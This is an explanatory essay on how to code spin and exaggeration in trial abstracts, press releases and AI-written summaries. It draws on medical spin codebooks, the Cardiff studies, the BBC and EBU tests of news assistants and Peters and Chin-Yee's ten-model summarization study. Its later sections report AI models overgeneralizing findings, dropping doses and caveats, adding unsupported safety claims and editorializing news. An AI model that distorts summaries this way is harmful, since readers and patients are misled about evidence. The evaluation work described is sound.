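*Double-blind, randomized trial comparing the efficacy and tolerability of fulvestrant versus anastrozole* (Osborne, Pippen and colleagues, 2002) reported the breast cancer trial in which time to progression did not differ significantly between the two drugs. A coder might treat its abstract as follows.

| Part | Wording | Code |
|---|---|---|
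| Title | states what the trial compared | no spin |
| Results | fulvestrant "was as effective as" anastrozole on time to progression | nonsignificance read as equivalence |
| Results | duration of response "significantly greater" with fulvestrant | no spin, because the primary result comes first and in full |
| Conclusion | "at least as effective" | nonsignificance read as equivalence |
| Conclusion | efficacy results "slightly favoring fulvestrant" | benefit claimed anyway |
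| Conclusion | "an additional treatment option" | recommendation for practice |

Both sections of the abstract contain spin. The conclusion has a high level of spin because it recommends the drug, doesn't call for further trials and doesn't acknowledge that the primary result was nonsignificant. The word "slightly" doesn't count as uncertainty, because it describes the size of the advantage without expressing doubt that there is one.

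A published judgement supports this coding. The abstract is one of 30 cancer abstracts with spin that Boutron and other researchers collected for a later experiment and Yun and colleagues reused. Two trained evaluators assessed every abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. The researchers then rewrote each abstract without spin, staying within 25 words of its original length.

The rewritten breast cancer abstract leaves out the medians of 19.0 and 10.8 months among responders and the comparison that added patients with stable disease to those who responded. But it still reports that duration of response was significantly greater with fulvestrant. So by the standard used in the rewriting, a favourable secondary result is acceptable if the abstract also reports the primary result and doesn't base its conclusion on the secondary one.

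The same rules work on summaries. Both of these are invented, and a model could have written either from the abstract.

> **Summary A.** In 400 postmenopausal women with advanced breast cancer, fulvestrant controlled the disease as well as anastrozole did. Among patients who responded, the median time before the cancer progressed was 19.0 months with fulvestrant and 10.8 months with anastrozole. Fulvestrant therefore appears to offer a longer-lasting benefit.

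> **Summary B.** Researchers tested whether fulvestrant delays the progression of advanced breast cancer longer than anastrozole in 400 postmenopausal women. The trial did not show a difference (hazard ratio 0.92, interval 0.74 to 1.14), though it could not rule out an advantage for fulvestrant or a small disadvantage. The same share of patients responded to each drug. Responses lasted longer with fulvestrant, but this was a secondary result.

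| Item | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on other significant results | yes, duration of response | no, it follows the primary result |
| Nonsignificance read as equivalence | yes, "as well as" | no |
| Benefit claimed anyway | yes, "longer-lasting benefit" | no |
| Acknowledges the nonsignificant primary result | no | yes |
| Uncertain wording | yes, "appears" | not needed |
| Call for further trials | no | not needed |
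| Level | moderate | no spin |

Two coders might disagree about whether the last sentence of Summary A is a new claim or continues the focus on duration of response. This would change their count of spin strategies but not their verdict that the summary contains spin, which is one reason to make the presence of spin the main measure.

Summary A is rated below the high level of spin only because it contains the word "appears". Adding the sentence "Larger trials should confirm this" would move it to the low level, but readers still wouldn't learn that the main comparison showed no significant difference. A language model can add a sentence like that to any summary, so an evaluator who reports only the rate of high spin could end up rewarding a model for boilerplate. It is safer to record uncertainty, calls for research, recommendations and acknowledgement of the primary result separately, and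 to give the last the most weight.

### Studies that are not randomized

The three strategies assume a randomized trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015) needed a different codebook for *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, because in nonrandomized studies a difference in outcomes may have nothing to do with the treatment.

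Lazarus and colleagues drew up a list from earlier work, tried it out on 15 articles, and then coded the abstracts of 128 studies from 25 journals. They found at least one kind of spin in 107 abstracts (84 percent), with a median of two kinds per abstract. These were the most common codes, along with the two that come directly from the 2010 codebook:

| Code | Abstracts (of 128) |
|---|---|
| Causal language | 68 (53%) |
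| Harms missing or played down | 34 (27%) |
| Promotional wording, such as "excellent" results | 33 (26%) |
| Unjustified recommendation for practice | 25 (20%) |
| Nonsignificance read as equivalence | 13 (10%) |
| Effect claimed despite a nonsignificant result | 7 (5%) |

A coder using only the 2010 codebook would have missed most of the spin in these abstracts. The wording can be quite ordinary, such as the claim that treatment "resulted in complete resolution" in a study where ten patients took an antiviral drug for an eye infection, with no comparison group.

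The rule for causal language is unusually precise, which makes it attractive for summaries. Coders mark a sentence if it has any of these features:

- a modal verb with the treatment as subject and the outcome as object, as in "surgical experience could shorten the duration" of an operation;
- a word that implies cause, such as "effective", "improve" or "enhance";
- a phrase that suggests proof, such as "the results demonstrate".

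Coders mark causal claims even when they are hedged, as in "could shorten", but not sentences that report only that two things occurred together, such as "patients showed improvements after treatment". Lazarus and colleagues made an exception for studies that used propensity scores or instrumental variables, two statistical methods used to compensate for the lack of random assignment. To apply this exception, a coder needs to know the study's methods as well as the wording of the summary.

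Lazarus and colleagues simplified the levels of spin for conclusions, keeping uncertainty and calls for further trials as criteria but dropping acknowledgement of the primary result. They rated 48 percent of conclusions high, 19 percent moderate and 13 percent low. These figures are not comparable with the 33.3 percent in the 2010 study because the two studies define "high" differently.

Borrowing codes can also change a verdict that seemed settled. As an example of playing down harms, Lazarus and colleagues cite a report that a drug switch "was well tolerated", when 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment because of them. The breast cancer abstract calls both drugs well tolerated without giving numbers, and the version rewritten to remove spin keeps that sentence. A coder with the longer list would at least want to check the adverse events before judging the sentence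 free of spin.

### Diagnostic tests

Studies of diagnostic accuracy compare a medical test with the best available way of finding out who has the disease. They typically produce two percentages: the share of ill people who test positive and the share of healthy people who test negative. These studies may have no treatment group and no P value, so the coder needs another standard for deciding whether "accurate" is a fair conclusion.

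In *Overinterpretation and misreporting of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013), Ochodo and colleagues dealt with this by separating actual overinterpretation from practices that merely make it easier. In 126 studies they found:

| Actual overinterpretation | Share | Practices that make it easier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly optimistic abstract | 23% | No calculation of sample size | 89% |
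| Conclusion doesn't match the aim | 8% | No stated hypothesis | 88% |
| Conclusion rests on selected subgroups | 6% | No confidence intervals for accuracy | 57% |
| Any of these | 31% | Unclear role for the test | 43% |

Most researchers hadn't stated a hypothesis, such as that the test would detect at least 90 percent of cases, with which a coder could compare the conclusion. If Ochodo and colleagues had counted a missing hypothesis as spin, they would have reported a rate near 90 percent instead of 31. Counting missing details separately from spin is a good rule for summaries too, because their missing details are common and often harmless.

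*Overinterpretation practices in systematic reviews of diagnostic accuracy studies* applies a later codebook to 112 reviews that combine such studies. Positive conclusions that didn't reflect the pooled accuracy were about equally common in abstracts (49 percent) and full texts (50 percent). Positive conclusions that ignored weaknesses in the underlying studies were much more common in abstracts (42 percent, compared with 23 percent in full texts), as were those that ignored disagreement among the studies (39 percent compared with 12). The optimism was already in the full texts, but the abstracts left out more of the cautions. A model that shortens the abstract further could well do the same, so it makes sense to give lost cautions their own code.

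### Reviews of treatments and the ranking of severity

In *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) compiled the list of 21 types of spin that most researchers use for review abstracts. They searched guidelines, methodological papers and published criticism, then refined what they found by interviewing one another. Their full classification, which also covers the main text, has 39 types, grouped into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inappropriate extrapolation. Lazarus and colleagues used the same three groups.

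They also ran an online survey to find out which types matter most. In it, 122 editors and methods specialists from Cochrane, an organization that produces systematic reviews, sorted the 21 types of spin into seven bins, from −3 (less severe) to +3 (more severe), by how likely each type was to distort a reader's interpretation.

| Rank | Type of spin in the abstract | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends a practice without support from the findings | 1.83 |
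| 2 | Title suggests a benefit without support from the findings | 1.43 |
| 3 | Reports or stresses favourable efficacy results selectively | 0.75 |
| 4 | Claims safety from a nonsignificant result with a wide interval | 0.46 |
| 5 | Claims a benefit although the studies are at high risk of bias | 0.43 |
| 9 | Claims a benefit despite reporting bias | −0.12 |
| 12 | Claims equivalence from a nonsignificant result with a wide interval | −0.19 |
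| 21 | Stresses a relative effect when the absolute effect is small | −0.96 |

Only the first two types stand out. The gaps between neighbouring ranks are mostly tiny, and the standard deviations are all above 1, so the experts disagreed a good deal. Yavchitz and colleagues add that they measured opinions about severity, not effects on readers, that only 26 percent of invited experts took part, and that severity depends on the case. Hiding a drug's effects on the heart is worse than leaving out nausea, although both fall under the same code.

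Galdino-Santos and colleagues later turned this ranking into a cut-off, rating an abstract as high in spin if it contains any of the nine most severe types. But the ninth type has a mean of −0.12, slightly toward the "less severe" end. It is also common in some fields. *Most Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses Reporting Clinical Outcomes of the Remplissage Procedure* (Doyle, Davey and colleagues, 2024) found it in 11 of 15 reviews of a shoulder operation. Moving the cut-off by one place could therefore change a study's headline result. Doyle and colleagues, who used the top 15 types, say that no threshold exists for an acceptable level of spin.

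Several of these codes depend on whether a confidence interval is "wide", which coders have to define. Galdino-Santos and colleagues call an interval for a risk ratio or odds ratio wide if its ends differ by more than 1.0. This is easy to apply, but it gives some strange results:

| Claim | Interval | Difference | Wide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin is "safe" (deaths, all patients) | 0.95 to 1.28 | 0.33 | no |
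| The same claim (deaths, burns patients) | 0.91 to 2.78 | 1.87 | yes |
| Survival is "similar" with two kinds of heart valve | 0.79 to 1.86 | 1.07 | yes |
| Fulvestrant is "at least as effective" | 0.74 to 1.14 | 0.40 | no |

Yavchitz and colleagues gave the albumin review as an example of a safety claim based on wide intervals, yet its main result passes this test. The breast cancer abstract would also pass if coders extended the rule to hazard ratios. The rule also depends on which treatment comes first in the ratio. An interval from 0.30 to 1.20 doesn't count as wide, but swapping the treatments turns it into 0.83 to 3.33, which does. A better rule would be to check whether the interval includes a difference that would matter to patients, such as a 10 percent rise in deaths. Someone has to choose that difference, preferably before coding starts.

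### Documents without a primary outcome

Chiu and colleagues compared codebooks for all these designs and sorted the practices into four categories that don't depend on the type of study. They suggest using these categories to build more general instruments. The categories also fit texts that aren't about research, as the invented examples in the last column show.

| Category | Example from medical research | Counterpart in a news or business summary |
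|---|---|---|
| Claims that the design can't support | causal language about a study without random assignment | "The law cut crime", when the story reports only that crime fell afterwards |
| Unjustified extrapolation or recommendation | advising doctors to use a treatment on the basis of observational data | one city's figures presented as a national trend |
| Selective reporting | nonsignificant results missing from the abstract | record sales without the fall in profit |
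| Data presented as stronger or more favourable | a nonsignificant result described as a "trend" | "officials confirmed", when one unnamed official made the claim |

Selective reporting is the hardest to code, because news stories and company reports rarely have anything as definite as a primary outcome. Galdino-Santos and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with reviews that didn't specify a primary outcome, and treated the first outcome in the results section as primary. The equivalent for news would be the headline or opening paragraph, but the writer chose those, so coders would be judging a slanted story by a standard its own writer set.

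Some business documents contain a forecast that can serve as a substitute for a primary outcome. Suppose a company forecasts 12 percent revenue growth and achieves 8 percent, which still makes it the company's best year ever. The three spin strategies from 2010 carry over easily. "Record revenue" focuses on another result, "growth broadly in line with plans" presents the shortfall as meeting the forecast, and "the strategy is paying off" claims success despite the shortfall.

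The largest tests on news so far have relied on journalists' judgement. *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) reports research that the BBC carried out in December 2024. According to Owen (2025), the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them questions about the news and prompted them to use BBC articles as sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics then reviewed the answers on criteria such as accuracy, impartiality and representation of BBC content.

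The reviewers rated each answer as having no issues, minor issues or significant issues. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) reports that 51 percent of answers had significant issues and 91 percent had some problem. The share of answers with errors in the use of BBC sources ranged from 15 percent for ChatGPT to 34 percent for Gemini.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the same four assistants in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of answers. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31 percent of answers and accuracy in 20 percent. EBU also lists missing context and editorialization, where an assistant adds its own opinions or slant, among the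 assistants' failures.

None of these figures is a rate of spin, and the 45 percent is a poor measure of slant. In the larger study, by the EBU and BBC, 76 percent of Gemini's answers had a significant issue and 72 percent had a significant sourcing issue, while the other assistants were all below 25 percent on sourcing. Across all assistants, 45 percent of answers had a significant issue and 31 percent had one with sourcing, so at most 14 percent can have had a significant problem with context or slant but none with sourcing or accuracy. Those answers are the most similar to a fully supported summary that misleads. An evaluator who cares about them should report context and slant separately rather than rely on an overall figure.

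The fall from 51 to 45 percent is also weak evidence of progress, because the number of newsrooms, countries and languages changed between the two studies. Both sets of figures are now out of date, although the EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The method is still useful, especially the choice of reviewers who knew the subject well enough to notice what an answer had left out.

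Its weakness, from the point of view of spin research, is that a reviewer who reads the answer first may decide what was essential only after seeing what is missing. To avoid this, two people could read the source before anyone sees a summary and write down three things:

- the main point, in one sentence;
- the facts or qualifications without which that point would mislead;
- the people or organizations that a slanted version would help or harm.

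Coders would then compare each summary with these notes. The two readers will sometimes disagree about a document's main point. If they can't agree, the document is a poor test of selective reporting, but coders can still use it for the other three categories.

### Distortion in the unfavourable direction

The medical codebooks miss the third item on that list because they cover only distortion that favours the treatment. Yavchitz and colleagues deliberately excluded the opposite kind, partly because earlier studies had done so and partly to give their survey participants one consistent definition.

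*Reverse spin bias* (2026) describes a pattern that such codebooks miss, in which a review finds a benefit but declines to recommend the treatment or advises against it. The researchers noticed this in many systematic reviews of e-cigarettes as an aid to quitting smoking, and a quick search on medical cannabis for pain turned up the same pattern. From 20 reviews, they catalogued five ways of dismissing a favourable finding: discounting the evidence base, discrediting the primary studies, appealing to fear, rejecting the type of treatment from the outset, and omitting findings.

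This shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. It was first noticed in reviews of e-cigarettes, and the only other treatment examined was also controversial. Some of the dismissals may also be justified. A reviewer who finds a benefit in badly run studies ought to discount it, and Yavchitz and colleagues' list classifies claiming a benefit despite a high risk of bias as spin. A cautious sentence could therefore be good practice by that list and still be coded as reverse spin under the other codebook.

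Coders can avoid most of this conflict by treating the finding and the confidence in it as separate items. "The studies found that more people quit, but most were at high risk of bias" passes on both. "There is no good evidence that e-cigarettes help people quit" leaves out the finding, and a coder should flag it unless the review found no evidence.

The gap matters more for language models than for trial authors. Researchers seldom have a reason to talk down their own treatment, so a one-sided codebook misses little in their writing. A model has no stake in the drug and could err in either direction, particularly if its developers have trained it to be cautious about medical advice. An example is this summary of the breast cancer trial: "Fulvestrant failed to beat an existing drug, and more of the patients who took it died." The summary is misleading because the percentages of deaths were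 35.4 and 33.5, with no test of the difference, yet no item in the 2010 codebook would flag it. Coders can easily fix this by applying each item in both directions and recording whether a distortion favors the treatment or counts against it.

### Results close to the significance threshold

The 2010 codebook also depends on a cut-off at P = .05. Two trials could both estimate a hazard ratio of 0.80, one with a confidence interval from 0.641 to 0.999 (P = .049) and the other with an interval from 0.639 to 1.001 (P = .051). The evidence is practically the same, but under the codebook, the conclusion "the drug delayed progression" is spin only in the second trial.

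The cut-off does have the advantage that researchers choose it before they see the data, just as they choose the primary outcome. The coder therefore holds them to their own test and doesn't have to decide how much evidence is enough. The exact value can differ between trials. Osborne and colleagues, for example, reported a 95.14 percent interval, which corresponds to a threshold of .0486. Their result, with P = .43, would be coded the same way under the usual threshold of .05.

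Statistical significance can also mislead in large studies, where a trivial difference may pass the test. Lazarus and colleagues give the example of a study of patients with schizophrenia who switched drugs. Its authors stressed a "significantly greater change" in one group, with P = .013, but the difference was 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The 2010 codebook doesn't cover this case, because the result was significant. Lazarus and colleagues have a code for it, but used it for only one of their 128 abstracts.

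An evaluator can reduce the dependence on the threshold by coding claims against the interval:

| Claim in the summary | What the interval must show |
|---|---|
| The treatment works better | it excludes "no difference" |
| The benefit is worthwhile | it also excludes benefits too small to matter |
| The treatments are equally good | it stays within a margin fixed in advance |
| The trial did not settle the question | it includes both no difference and a difference that matters |

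For the breast cancer trial, the last claim fits if an 8 percent lower rate of progression, let alone 26 percent, would matter to patients. The first row still has a cut-off, and the two imaginary trials fall on opposite sides of it. Coders can mark trials with P values between, say, .03 and .08 as borderline, and the evaluator can report the rate of spin with and without them. If excluding the borderline trials changes the result of a comparison between two models, the comparison doesn't establish which model produces less spin.

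## Coding whether a claim grew stronger between two texts

A coder needs the result behind a conclusion, such as a P value or a confidence interval, to code it as spin. Researchers at Cardiff University instead compare two texts about the same study and ask whether the second makes a stronger claim than the first. For example, if a paper reports that wine drinkers had more cancer and the press release says that wine causes cancer, the claim has grown stronger. A coder can see this without knowing whether wine causes cancer. The same comparison works for a source and a model's summary of it.

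Comparing strength detects only the distortion that the second writer added, because it treats the first text as the standard. A summary that repeats "at least as effective" from the breast cancer abstract therefore passes, as it would in the usual faithfulness checks.

### The Cardiff scales

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, collected the health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. There were 462, and the researchers matched them with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. Coders placed each text on these scales:

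| Scale | Levels, from weakest to strongest |
|---|---|
| Advice | none; implicit; explicit, but not to the reader; explicit and to the reader |
| Causal claims | no relation; correlation ("associated with"); ambiguous ("linked to"); conditional ("might increase"); "can increase"; plain cause ("increases") |
| Relevance to humans | explicitly about animals or cells; implicitly about humans; explicitly about humans |

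The causal scale has a seventh level for texts that make no statement about the relationship, and the comparison excludes those texts. Coders used the causal scale only for observational studies, which can rarely show causes, and the third scale only for research on animals, cells or simulations. If a press release about a rodent experiment refers to "a pregnant woman's stress", it would be at the top of the third scale.

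A press release or news story counts as exaggerated if its level is higher than the paper's. For causal claims, the coders read only the title and first two sentences of a press release or story, because news writers put the main claim first. In the paper, they read the abstract and the whole discussion and coded the strongest statement. A press release that makes a strong causal claim therefore doesn't count as exaggerated if even one sentence in the paper's discussion makes an equally strong claim. Using the same rule for summaries favors the summarizer, which is reasonable as long as the evaluator reports this with the results.

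Sumner and colleagues argued that pressure to publish leads most authors to claim at least as much as their evidence allows, so a stronger claim in a press release probably goes too far. They did not assume that the papers were right, and they accepted that some are too cautious and that a stronger press release can then be justified.

### How often claims grew stronger

The Cardiff group repeated the exercise twice. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues coded 534 press releases from leading journals such as the Lancet and Nature, along with 582 news stories, in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016). Bratton, Adams and colleagues returned to the same 20 universities and coded 348 press releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019).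 The table gives the share of press releases whose claims were stronger than the paper's, with 95 percent intervals.

| Scale | Universities, 2011 | Journals, 2011 | Universities, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% (33–46) | 23% (17–28) | 51% (40–62) |
| Causal claims | 33% (26–40) | 21% (15–27) | 27% (21–35) |
| Relevance to humans | 36% (28–46) | 11% (5–17) | 21% (15–30) |

Each percentage is a share of the press releases to which that scale applied. The 40 percent for advice, for example, is 85 of the 213 cases in which the paper, the press release or a news story gave any advice. It would be 18 percent of all 462 press releases. An evaluation of summaries should also count only the cases where a given exaggeration was possible, because a model given few observational studies has few chances to report a correlation as a cause.

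In 2014 most of the universities signed an agreement to mention animal research openly, and Bratton and colleagues think this likely caused the fall in the last row. That explanation has little to do with hype. Researchers and press officers told the Cardiff group that one reason for leaving animals out of a press release was to avoid drawing attention to a university's animal laboratories. Readers of the earlier press releases could still mistake a mouse study for a human one.

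The researchers then checked whether news stories were exaggerated more often when the press release was, and reported the link as an odds ratio. Odds are the share of cases where something happens divided by the share where it doesn't. When the press release was exaggerated, 81 percent of news stories were too, which corresponds to odds of 4.3. When it wasn't, 18 percent were, which corresponds to odds of 0.22. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of about 20.

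| Scale and sample | News exaggerated when the press release was | News exaggerated when it was not | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, universities 2011 | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5–12) |
| Advice, journals 2011 | 46% | 25% | 2.4 (1.3–4.5) |
| Advice, universities 2014–15 | 49% | 60% | 0.7 (0.3–1.5) |
| Causal, universities 2011 | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6–51) |
| Causal, journals 2011 | 80% | 26% | 10.9 (3.9–30) |
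| Causal, universities 2014–15 | 82% | 16% | 23.7 (9.0–62) |
| Humans, universities 2011 | 86% | 10% | 56 (15–211) |
| Humans, universities 2014–15 | 72% | 9% | 26.5 (6.1–116) |

The results for causal claims are very stable. About four in five news stories were exaggerated when the press release was, compared with roughly one in five when it wasn't. These data are observational, so they can't prove that journalists copied the press release. Something in the paper could have led a press officer and a journalist to the same exaggeration independently. But journalists are known to rely heavily on press releases, and copying is the simplest explanation.

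### Caveats, and whether exaggeration pays

Press officers might exaggerate because they expect more coverage. Among the 2011 university press releases, exaggerated ones got into the news more often, by about 7 percentage points on each scale, but none of the differences was significant. In the journal sample, press releases with exaggerated advice received less coverage (34 percent, compared with 53). Those with exaggerated causal claims received more (66 percent, compared with 49), but this difference could be due to chance.

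Bratton and colleagues concluded from such results that there appears to be "no benefit to exaggerating results" in terms of coverage. This is close to treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of no difference. For causal claims in 2011, the interval ran from 9 points less coverage to 22 points more, and a 22-point increase would matter to a press office. They also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news (interval 1.02 to 2.04). However, they describe an experiment in which trainee journalists chose between press releases that differed only in the strength of the causal claim and the presence of a caveat, and neither appeared to affect their choices. If exaggeration does increase coverage, the effect is probably modest.

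The combined university and journal samples contained 996 press releases. Of those about observational research, only 14 percent warned readers about the causal claim. Caveats didn't seem to put journalists off, since 63 percent of press releases with one reached the news, compared with 47 percent of those without. News stories were also more likely to include a caveat about causes when the press release had one (46 percent) than when it didn't (10 percent).

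Caveats and exaggeration were unrelated in the press releases. Press officers did not systematically add caveats to balance strong claims, and press releases with caveats were not more cautious in general. This is another reason to give lost cautions their own code. A summary could keep "associated with" but drop the warning about other explanations, or keep the warning but claim causation in its headline.

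### Problems with the advice and causal scales

In 2014–15, exaggerated advice in press releases was no longer linked to exaggerated advice in news, which Bratton and colleagues attribute to the scale. For example, if a study finds less disease among people who eat chocolate, a responsible press officer may add that readers shouldn't overindulge. The paper contains no such advice, so the coder marks an exaggeration, although the scale was meant to detect advice to eat more chocolate. Advice may also be properly reworded for a different audience. "Doctors should consider" in a journal may become "ask your doctor" in a newspaper, which would move the text up a level on the scale.

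A summary for patients would have the same problem. An evaluator could instead code whether the summary recommends something that the source doesn't, ignoring whom the advice addresses and any warnings that nobody would dispute. That would make the scale less simple, because the coder would have to judge which warnings are uncontroversial.

The causal scale, which is ordered by the logic of the words, has more levels than readers consistently distinguish. Later research from the Cardiff group found that readers don't consistently rank "might increase" above "linked to" or "associated with", though they do rank "can cause" and plain causal statements higher. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, therefore used only two levels. They counted everything up to "might" and "may" as suitable for observational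 evidence, and "can cause" or anything stronger as an overstatement.

Under a definition similar to the two-level one, 19 percent of the 2011 university press releases were overstated, compared with 33 percent under the original scale. The link between press releases and news remained, so the longer scale had not created it. But a good part of the original exaggeration rate came from distinctions that readers may not notice. The short scale is therefore the better choice for summaries, and it is also quicker to apply.

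With the two-level scale, Bratton and colleagues found overstatements in 28 percent of press releases from early 2014 (interval 16 to 45) and 13 percent from early 2015 (6 to 25), just after the first Cardiff study appeared. They do not claim that the study caused the fall. The coders knew the purpose of the comparison, so the researchers removed every mention of the year from the texts beforehand. Evaluators who compare models with each other or with people can similarly remove model names and formatting typical of a model.

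The 2020 analysis also shows that comparing the strength of claims in two texts can miss overstatement already present in the first. An estimated 40 percent of the 168 papers made causal claims from observational data. Bratton and colleagues had to exclude these papers because a press release could not make their claims any stronger.

### Ten language models and 4,900 summaries

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the largest test of this kind on language models. The researchers collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals and four multidisciplinary ones, such as *Nature* and *Science*. The 100 articles all reported clinical studies. The researchers registered the study design and coding criteria in advance, which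 limited their freedom to choose the analysis after seeing the data.

They were interested in scope, meaning how many people or situations a claim covers. Coders looked for three features in the statements of results:

- **Generic claims.** These describe a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective". The reader can't tell whether this means some parents or nearly all.
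- **Present tense.** "The drug reduced pain" describes the patients in the study, whereas "the drug reduces pain" suggests that it works in general.
- **Recommendations.** The summary moves from "patients benefited" to "doctors should offer the treatment".

A text's conclusion is "generalized" if the text has at least one of these features and "restricted" if it has none. If the source's conclusion is restricted and the summary's is generalized, the model has overgeneralized.

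Because many of the summaries share an abstract and so are not independent, Peters and Chin-Yee used a mixed logistic regression, which in its basic form is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{source}} + \beta_{\text{temperature}} + \beta_{\text{prompt}} + \beta_{\text{test}} + u_i.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that text $j$ about abstract $i$ has a generalized conclusion. The $\beta$ terms are the effects of who wrote the text (the original authors or a model), the model's settings, the prompt and the round of testing. The term $u_i$ accounts for some abstracts being more likely than others to have generalized summaries. Raising $e$ to the power of a $\beta$ gives an odds ratio. For all models combined, $\beta$ was 0.693, so the odds of a generalized conclusion were $e^{0.693}$, or 2.0, times as high in the summaries as in the abstracts.

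The models vary widely around the average. In this table, the adjusted odds ratios compare each model's summaries with the original abstracts. The other columns count generalized conclusions in summaries of the 100 medical abstracts. Twenty of those original abstracts had a generalized conclusion.

| Model | Odds ratio | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
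| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 39 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 9.0 | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 3.2 | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 2.6 | 51 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.6 | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 2.4 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.3 | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.7 | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3 | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 0.9 | 19 | – | – |

LLaMA 3.3 produced 89 summaries with a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts, which is about four and a half times as many. The odds ratio is much larger, at 39, because odds ratios grow very quickly when one of the shares is close to 100 percent. Evaluators who report odds ratios should give the plain shares as well, so that readers don't take 39 to mean "39 times as often".

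Peters and Chin-Yee report that six models generalized significantly more than the abstracts and that the Claude models did not. But ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar results. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41 summaries with generalized conclusions (odds ratio 2.4, P = .047), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 (odds ratio 2.3, P = .064). Only the first P value is below .05, and neither meets the stricter threshold of .025 that the researchers had set for this analysis. The evidence that Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ from the six models is stronger.

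Newer models did worse in some comparisons but not all. LLaMA 3.3 did much worse than LLaMA 2, and ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo. But ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, generalized less often than GPT-4 Turbo on the medical abstracts, and DeepSeek had no earlier version to compare it with. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training models on human ratings may reward confident, widely applicable answers, but their study wasn't designed to test this.

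In the multidisciplinary journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts already had generalized conclusions, so models had few chances to overgeneralize. Most of the difference between models and authors therefore comes from medicine.

### Comparison with expert summaries

For the 100 clinical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with short summaries by medical experts, one per article, published in NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not generalize significantly more than the articles, but the models' summaries did. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70).

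The paper's abstract reports this as "nearly five times more likely", which again treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of shares. If 40 percent of the expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76 percent of the models' summaries had one, not quite twice as many. The figure is also an average over six sets of summaries with very different odds ratios: 2.1 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, between 3.2 and 6.5 in three rounds with ChatGPT-4, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

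Even so, this is the most valuable comparison in the study, because it shows what a competent person would have written from the same article. It rules out the explanation that any short summary must generalize this much. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that the experts were writing for other experts, and that a university press office might do worse. That seems likely, given how many press releases the Cardiff researchers found exaggerated.

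### Temperature and the accuracy prompt

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable one. Summaries written at temperature 0 had 76 percent lower odds of a generalized conclusion than those written at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the lower setting to users who can change it, though most people who use a chatbot through its website can't.

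The simple prompt just asked for a summary. Surprisingly, the accuracy prompt, which told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's generalized summaries rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, and its count fell from 31 to 24. Another prompt, which told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

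Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to trying not to think of a pink elephant and then being unable to stop, but they present the idea as untested. Another possible explanation is that a request for accuracy makes models write in a more authoritative style, with more flat statements in the present tense. Under the coding scheme, these would count as overgeneralizations even if the content had hardly changed. Coding the same summaries for omitted patient groups, doses and time limits would help distinguish the two explanations.

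### Does a change of tense mislead anyone?

The codes are easy to apply because they are based on grammar, but this is also their main weakness. Two examples from Peters and Chin-Yee show the range of cases.

The following two summaries both count as overgeneralizations. In the first case, an abstract reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specified doses, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. This summary drops the doses, the period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and adds a claim about safety. In the second case, an abstract reported that drinking coffee did not result in significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results "suggest" coffee "does not significantly increase"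 these heartbeats, which changes the past tense to the present and adds a hedge.

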